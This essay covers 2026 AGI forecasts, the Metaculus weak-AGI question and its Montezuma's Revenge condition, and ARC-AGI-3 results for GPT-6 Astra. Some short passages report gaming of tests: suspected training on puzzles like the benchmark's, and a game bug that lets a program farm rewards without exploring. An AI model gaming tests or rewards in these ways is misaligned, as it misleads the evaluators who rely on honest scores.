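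Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. In 2023, people who named the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The survey weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which method is more accurate. Forecasts probably did shorten after 2022, since even 34 years is less than the earlier survey's combined figure of 37.

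These effects are much larger than any change that followed the game victories. The mix of respondents also matters. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected a wait of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Someone comparing two surveys with different questions or samples could easily find a shift of ten or twenty years and mistakenly attribute it to a recent game victory.

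### What people infer from one success

Researchers know more than most people about how game programs work, so the public might react differently. Experiments give some idea of how non-experts reason about AI, but they are mostly about language models and question-answering, not famous matches.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from mathematics to law.

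For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A right answer made them more confident only about questions that seemed related, so they did not treat every right answer as a sign of general ability. But their sense of which questions were related did not always match the model's abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

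*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives more support to the idea that people over-generalise. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. This is hard to reconcile with the small reactions that Vafa and colleagues found, since anyone who thinks abilities go together should learn something about all of them from each answer. Perhaps one answer is too little evidence to make most people revise an estimate.

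*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge an AI by what is difficult for humans. Their expectations therefore rise sharply when it succeeds at a task people find hard and fall sharply when it fails at an easy one, even when neither result is strong evidence of its overall performance. Go is among the hardest games people play, so by this account a win at Go should raise expectations far more than is warranted. The same habit would make people too dismissive of an AI after a silly mistake, such as Watson answering "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about U.S. cities.

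More recently, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reported that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Its three studies used easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task. People may make this mistake because they have seen AI do difficult things and expect it to save a lot of time on easy ones, but the studies did not test this explanation.

None of these experiments measured whether a game victory changes the date at which people expect general AI. Experts also sometimes expect faster AI progress than the public does, and raise their forecasts more. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. The institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans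 10. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average rating had risen by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

Press headlines can present a few people's forecasts as the view of a whole field. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the forecasts that changed in November 2026 under a headline in which "experts" thought superintelligent AI might arrive the next year. Some well-known forecasters think so, but the typical expert in the surveys has given much later dates.

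### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects general AI in 2050, if it comes this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone who has done exceptionally well in forecasting contests, expects it in 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect anything that happened in the autumn.

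The experts on this panel have tended to underestimate short-term progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. These results suggest that the 2050 date may be too late, but they don't prove it, because people can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that the remaining work is hard.

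The AI Futures Project bases its much shorter timelines on measurements of AI's effect on software and research work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements of task length. They considered task length a weak guide because nobody knows what length would correspond to fully automated programming. Their timelines shortened only slightly in August 2026.

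The large change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR combined many test scores into one index and estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

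METR guessed that by October 2026 AI's own contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario their group had published in 2025. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. The group later moved this forecast to 2027.

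This evidence bears on the forecast much more directly than a game result does. If AI speeds up AI research, later systems should arrive sooner, whereas a program that wins at Go hastens the next advance only by attracting money and people. But the evidence comes from one company, the 80% is explicitly a guess, and the public report omits the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, as games do, so progress on vaguer work may be slower.

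The same forecasters had estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later revised the estimate to 75%.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions, because an AI that can replace AI researchers might still be unable to do every other office job. But most of the disagreement seems real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several prominent people who shortened their timelines after METR's report, but notes that many sceptics remain. Past accuracy does not yet favour either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's developments about as well as people who expected it later.

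## Montezuma's Revenge: an Atari game inside a forecast of general AI

One widely quoted forecast of general AI depends directly on a game. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) asks forecasters when someone will announce a single AI system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. The standard is the Loebner Silver Prize, which no chatbot ever won.
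- Score at least 90% on Winograd sentences, where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

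The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. It also requires the system to be "unified", which rules out four separate programs bundled together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees during the game. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers would settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author, who posts as Anthony, will decide by majority vote with two AI experts he chooses.

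### A game with almost no rewards

*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms full of ladders, ropes, keys and skulls. By 2020 it was a standard test for learning programs because it gives points so rarely. As *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder before earning anything. The first reward, a key, takes about 70 correct decisions to reach, and falling or touching the skull on the way kills the explorer.

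A reinforcement-learning program starts with roughly random moves and repeats whatever earns points. If random moves never reach the key, the program has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's DQN, which had learned to play many other Atari games well, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours of play, more than nine times the limit in the Metaculus question. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported the same score for A3C, another leading method, whose trained player usually died almost at once. An expert human scores 4,367, according to *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017).

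People do better partly because they already know what the objects are. Someone who has never played can guess that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) made this point when every deep-learning attempt at the game had failed. Its remedy was to start the program from saved points in human games. The game therefore tested background knowledge as well as exploration. This matters for today's general models because they were trained on a great deal of text about ladders, keys and skulls.

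### The breakthroughs of 2018

Several teams got much further in 2018 by giving their programs help that an ordinary player doesn't have. Two of them used human demonstrations, one in the form of YouTube videos. Both claimed to be the first to solve the whole first level, according to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019). Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI used only a single recorded game. They started their program near the end of the recording, where the next reward was only a few moves away, and moved the starting point earlier each time the program did as well as the human.

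Later that year, a team at Uber introduced Go-Explore, which needed no demonstration. It saved the game whenever it reached somewhere new, and it explored by restoring one of those saves and playing at random from there. In a second stage, a network learned to follow the best routes reliably.

Researchers disagreed about whether such results solved the game. The hard part is finding the first rewards, and a demonstration shows the program where they are. Restoring a saved game also lets the program skip the dangerous trip back. But people learn games by watching others too, and engineers training a robot in simulation can restore any state they like. Both arguments seem reasonable, because the first is about what the game was supposed to test and the second is about whether the method is useful.

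For the Metaculus question, saved games would probably not count as "standard controls", though the wording is less clear about demonstrations. The time limit is also a problem. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports tests in which Go-Explore found all 24 rooms in 62% of runs, with the median successful run taking 42 million frames. That is about twice the limit of 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames, even though Go-Explore skips the trips back.

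The question's focus on rooms made sense, because a program can score highly without exploring. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. A player who jumps from the rope while carrying a key can lose the key and still collect a reward. Since the key in the first room reappears after a while, a program can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely.

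*Montezuma's Revenge* is still hard for programs that learn from scratch. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent that learns its own longer actions, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder. It outscored three other learning agents at the game, but none of the four beat the human reference score, even after 200 million frames of training.

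### Two questions with similar names

Metaculus also has a harder question about the "first general AI system", which requires passing a two-hour Turing test, robotic skills and expertise in many fields. Writers sometimes confuse it with the weaker question. For example, the 2025 essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* lists the two-hour test among the weaker question's conditions.

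The table separates the forecasts. The figures up to 2023 come from the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later figures come from Metaculus itself, where the weaker question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI | Source |
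|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

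The early swings are hard to interpret. The 2050 forecast came from only about 20 people, and the predicted date then moved more than ten years earlier and back again before its large fall in 2022.

### Why Gato moved the date

In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a large language model that made the language conditions look closer to being met. In May DeepMind published Gato, which was more relevant to the requirement that one system do everything, because it was a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

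After Gato was announced, one Metaculus forecaster explained that their main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If researchers never found this combination exciting, such a system might be announced long after a determined team could have built it. Gato did both kinds of task, so the forecaster moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026. The community forecast had been 2042 when theirs was 2034.

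That was a reasonable response, although Gato provided little evidence about *Montezuma's Revenge* itself. It had learned its games by imitating recordings of other programs, so its results did not show that it could explore an unfamiliar game. The forecaster had mainly learned something about what researchers would choose to build. The forecaster also concluded that AI was now unlikely to far exceed the required abilities before somebody met the conditions. This looks too confident in hindsight, because someone still had to run the specific test.

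Gato and PaLM can't account for the whole fall from 2042 to January 2026, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 also appeared during that year. In the online discussion *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, readers looking at a graph of the harder question also disagreed about when the change began. One saw it begin in December 2021, before either paper, while another thought the data too noisy to identify a month. Their disagreement is only indirect evidence about the easier question.

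The same discussion includes two extrapolations of the falling forecast. Both gave dates for general AI that have now passed, while the forecast itself is still years away. A straight line fitted to the harder question's forecast dates moved 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed, and implied that general AI would arrive in October 2025. A line fitted only to the dates since the start of 2022 gave October 31, 2023.

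### "Only the Atari game is left"

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had met three of the four conditions and that only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. "The labs could do the funniest thing right now," he added, as quoted in gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. He was presumably joking that a company could bring about "weakly general AI" by getting its model to play a game from 1984.

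Mollick's list names three different models, but the question requires a single one. Newer models can probably do all three tasks, but a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams, and companies seldom reveal what is in their training data. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. For example, a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise a chatbot by its refusal. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, so a public chatbot could fail this test however capable it became.

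Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) misidentified the missing game, suggesting *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*, and noted that DQN had mastered Atari games in 2015. DQN could learn those two games because they give points almost at once. Anyone who relied on the article would have thought that the last condition was easy, or even that AI had met it ten years earlier.

The 2025 essay about Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, made a more serious case that AI had already met the condition in spirit. Its author built a simple platform game that Operator could see well enough to play. Operator worked out some of the rules but could not climb the ladder, because it failed to notice its own slow progress. It won after the author told it to keep pressing "up". The author admitted that the real game's graphics and controls were far beyond Operator. This restricted demonstration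 is some evidence that Operator could reason about such a game, but it would not get far in *Montezuma's Revenge*, since it needed help to climb a ladder even in the simplified version.

### GPT-6 Astra gets to level 3

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the real *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model had just scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The game paused while the model thought, and the run stopped at level 3.

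This is much further than the early learning programs got, and the pauses are a weak objection. Atari research normally uses an emulator that waits for the program's next move, so DQN had no time pressure either. The Metaculus limit also seems to apply to the amount of play, since it allows "the equivalent of" 100 hours. Because of the pauses, though, the run provides little evidence of whether Astra could play at a person's speed.

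The rooms are a bigger problem, because a player can finish the first level without seeing all of them. Astra could therefore have reached level 3 without meeting the condition, and a good player has little reason to visit unnecessary rooms. To settle this, someone would have to tell the model to explore every room and record where it went.

Astra may also not have "learned" the game in the sense the question intended. The model has probably read descriptions of *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps including complete walkthroughs. A person may read a walkthrough too, but in 2020 the condition tested whether a system could discover the route from the screen.

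The question was still open in the site's latest listing, which may predate Krug's run. The median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The resolution date will be the day someone first publicly described the winning system and its abilities, even if the judges accept it later, so the official date of "weakly general AI" may already have passed.

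### Two ways the date misleads

Many people treat this date as a forecast of general AI. The Decoder promised "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline, although the article explained both questions. *Metaculus Monday* called the subject "first AGI" but warned that the conditions were easier to achieve than full human-level intelligence. Metaculus encouraged the confusion by introducing the question with surveys about when AI would match human intelligence. The four tasks are short, and a system could pass them all without being able to do an ordinary office job for a week.

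Some forecasters may be answering the broader question too. Metaculus separately asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median in the latest listing is 28 months. But the forecasts for weakly general and general AI are 38 months apart, and superintelligence should not arrive before general AI. The mismatch was larger in October 2025, when the two figures were 33 and 68 months. This suggests that the three forecasts are inconsistent, though it doesn't prove that anyone ignored the conditions, because different people answer each question and subtracting one median from another is only a rough check.

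The other difficulty is that the date includes a wait that has nothing to do with ability. Roughly,

date of announcement = date when one system could meet all four conditions + time until somebody shows that it does

News about either part can move the forecast. The forecaster who went from 2034 to 2026 expected a shorter second part after Gato. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Companies have little to gain from checking 24 rooms of an old game, so the second part could last for years after the first ends.

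This may explain why the two Metaculus forecasts have changed by such different amounts. Between October 2025 and the latest listing, the date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier. The date for weakly general AI moved only six weeks, although progress towards the harder goal should usually help with the easier one. That date had less room to move because it was only two years away to begin with, but doubt about whether anyone would run the test probably also limited the change.

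In March 2026 Mollick, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, pointed out that forecasters now expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. This can only be true of the months between the forecast's drop in spring 2022 and ChatGPT's release that November, because the date was 2042 before the drop. But the forecast did move from January 2026 to September 2027 while language models improved enormously. Someone who took it as a measure of progress would conclude that general AI had become more distant since 2023, but the forecasters may only have noticed that nobody was trying to get AI to play Montezuma's Revenge.

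## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: from under 1% to 99.9% in six months

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently an AI system learns something new. Models could not have read walkthroughs for most of its games, because the designers made those games for the test and kept them secret. The best language model at the time scored 0.37%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one kind of software around it and 99.9% with another. Three days later, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived.

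### Measuring learning instead of skill

Chollet set out the idea behind the test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, for example, practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could play nothing else. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to using existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

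His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles on coloured grids, and the solver had to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that language models did poorly on this version for five years, until OpenAI's first reasoning models. Models took about a year to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving a test puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for translating numbers into colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

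ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys, so a model gets much less help from its training text than it would in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

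Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. Outside researchers can therefore test their own systems only on the public games, as *Schema* (2026) did on all 183 public levels. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize doesn't count scores on them. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

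### How the scoring works

ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI takes to finish a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a limit slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it earns 25%.

An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 15. A model that plays three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a person scores only 25%, although it has worked out the whole game.

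In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes a level therefore scores at least 4% on it, so the 1% score in the example cannot occur in official tests.

The designers squared the ratio to penalise brute force. The winner of a preview competition in summer 2025 was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the network finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%, but took about 256,000 actions. For the full release, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some opening levels to be easier.

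Action efficiency is narrower than Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. It measures how much experience a system needs in the new game, but ignores how much training it had beforehand and how long it computes between moves. A language model may have been trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and this does not lower its score.

### The March launch

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated on 25 March, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 0.26% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.37%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.25% and Grok-4.20 got 0.00%. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.37% by completing only the first level of four or five of the 55 semi-private games at human efficiency.

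Several accounts took this as a sign that general AI was far away. In *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Harvey (2026) compared the games to an unfamiliar app that a person works out in two minutes. He wrote that AI could not do this "at all", though he expected models to pass eventually. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) concluded that there was "a long way to go" before AGI.

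The human score is easy to misread. ARC Prize required only that at least two people out of about ten finish each game, but Harvey wrote that every human tester had solved every game on the first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten testers finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

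The 42% probably understates what determined people could do. Testers earned only $5 extra for each game they solved, and half the attempts in the whole study ended within seven and a half minutes, although people had at least 20 minutes. But the figure does show that a typical person would not have scored 100%. The models still scored far below a typical person.

### Complaints about the formula

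The forum user momom2 made the most detailed criticism in *momom2's shortform*, calling the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis that will produce the result one wants. People scored 100% because the formula defined their baseline as 100%. momom2 guessed from the paper's graphs that the average person would score 40–80%. momom2 also saw no good reason to square the ratio, and argued that squaring it and giving hard levels extra weight made the test informative only about systems near human level.

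ARC Prize changed part of the scoring formula in April. The baseline for each level had been the second-best tester's number of actions, but ARC Prize decided this gave too much weight to luck and switched to the median among testers who had finished the level. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. The models' scores hardly changed, and the new leader, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

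The squaring mattered less than the critics feared. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had itself expected models to need many more actions even in games they could solve. The low scores in March therefore probably came mostly from levels the models never finished, which would also have earned nothing under a gentler formula.

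### Complaints about the bare interface

The other main complaint was that ARC Prize tested the models without a harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. In a short prompt, ARC Prize told the models only that they were playing a game and should try to win. momom2 compared this to banning a model from reasoning step by step, and predicted that models would solve the test easily once developers trained them to build their own harnesses.

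Language models' attempts at Pokémon in 2025 had already shown how much a harness could contribute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played *Pokémon Red* in public and won three of the eight badges needed to reach the final battles. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, and Google's chief executive celebrated. But the independent engineer who ran the attempt had given Gemini information from the game's memory, a map of the places it had visited, and Gemini-based helper programs to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. He asked people not to treat the run as a benchmark or compare it directly with Claude's, because the two models had different tools and information.

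Knoop made a similar objection to earlier game victories. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he believed researchers had done much of the hard thinking for the programs that won at Go and Dota by building the search, the feedback and other game-specific parts. He also pointed out that models had trouble exploring and choosing a strategy even in Pokémon, which their training data covered extensively.

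ARC Prize's main evidence against harnesses was an experiment with one built by researchers at Duke University. The harness let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves, and the researchers developed it on three public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* presents these results as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

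The evidence is weaker than that. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the paper names as the harness's targets, so the harness seems to have helped with one new game and not the other. BP35 was also much harder for people, with only 2 of 14 testers finishing it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The experiment does show that Opus could read the grid and send moves well enough to play at least one of the games, so the bare interface did not make success impossible.

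Chollet replied to the critics more generally that if ordinary people can handle a new game without instructions or special tools, a true AGI should not need help made for the task either. His argument seems right about hand-made strategies but is less convincing about memory, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested Astra with both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. If a model works something out in its hidden reasoning but doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and to shorten long conversations so that the model can continue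 from its earlier work.

These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
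| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The 99.9% score is the best of six runs, but the other five scored close to it. The adapter runs also cost less, because Astra did not have to keep working out the same things again.

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with reasoning off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while the harness discards hidden reasoning after each move. The adapter also raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning off, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

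TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the software around Astra. That headline goes too far, because any developer can use the same features and the adapter contains no strategy for these games, unlike the Pokémon harness with its helper for boulder puzzles. But TNW is right that a common comparison is misleading. Many reports, including some of TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The increase is very large either way, but the increase to 99.9% reflects both a better model and a better memory.

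ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies when each must manage its own notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. This seems closer to the human test, because testers could remember thoughts they hadn't written down. It is also closer to how people use these models.

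### Fewer actions than people

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize as describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". If anything, "parity" understates Astra's performance on these games, because the baseline includes only people who finished the level, and on the harder levels they were often a minority.

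Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes and found that the model had invented a compact shorthand, close to algebra, for object positions, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat that test as a comparison with people.

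### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman did not quite claim that Astra was AGI. Brockman had said that it was not unreasonable to think the era had begun, and that people might later see this moment as its start.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less careful, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang has a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

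On launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang that the label applied, though it thought his post sounded more like marketing than measurement. Unlike Huang, Forrester had published its own definition, in August 2025. But the first stage in that definition, "competent AGI", requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far less than most people mean by general AI. Forrester also wrote that this stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, but it had itself forecast the stage for 2026 to 2030.

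The test's creators were more cautious. ARC Prize called Astra's results meaningful progress but repeated that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". TNW reports that Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Chollet considered progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expected AGI sooner, but it gives no date for AGI. He had better reason to revise his forecast than most people who followed the news. He defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, and Astra's result contradicted that expectation.

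### Is this result evidence of breadth?

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five each won at the one game their developers had built them to play. Astra is a general model that also writes software and proves theorems, and it learned dozens of games that nobody had described to it. Earlier programs could not have attempted this. Astra's result leaves much less reason to doubt that language models can work out unfamiliar rules by experiment or choose a goal without instructions.

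The history of the series somewhat supports a broader reading. Knoop argues that progress on the earlier tests marked changes that soon mattered elsewhere. OpenAI's reasoning models made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and models did well on ARC-AGI-2 a year later, around the time coding agents became really useful. But these are only two cases, chosen by the test's own creators, and other benchmarks improved in the same months.

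Other tests give a mixed picture of how general Astra's improvement was. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra came first by a clear margin on the research group Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, gave Astra 61 points for general ability, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison noted on launch day in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). On a test of economically valuable tasks, Astra scored about 80 rating points below Sol. If learning new games used an ability that most work also needs, one would expect a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% to bring clearer gains. Perhaps those tests depend more on knowledge and practised skills than on learning from scratch, or perhaps Astra's gains are useful mainly for small worlds with exact rules.

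It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The semi-private games differ from the public ones in their mechanics, which offers real protection. But a developer could still train a model on large numbers of invented games in the same format, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles, and OpenAI has revealed little about how it trained Astra. ARC Prize also acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games to its developer's servers. The fully private games would avoid this risk, but they are for a competition that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as offline and limited to one graphics processor and nine hours. Those conditions rule out a model like Astra.

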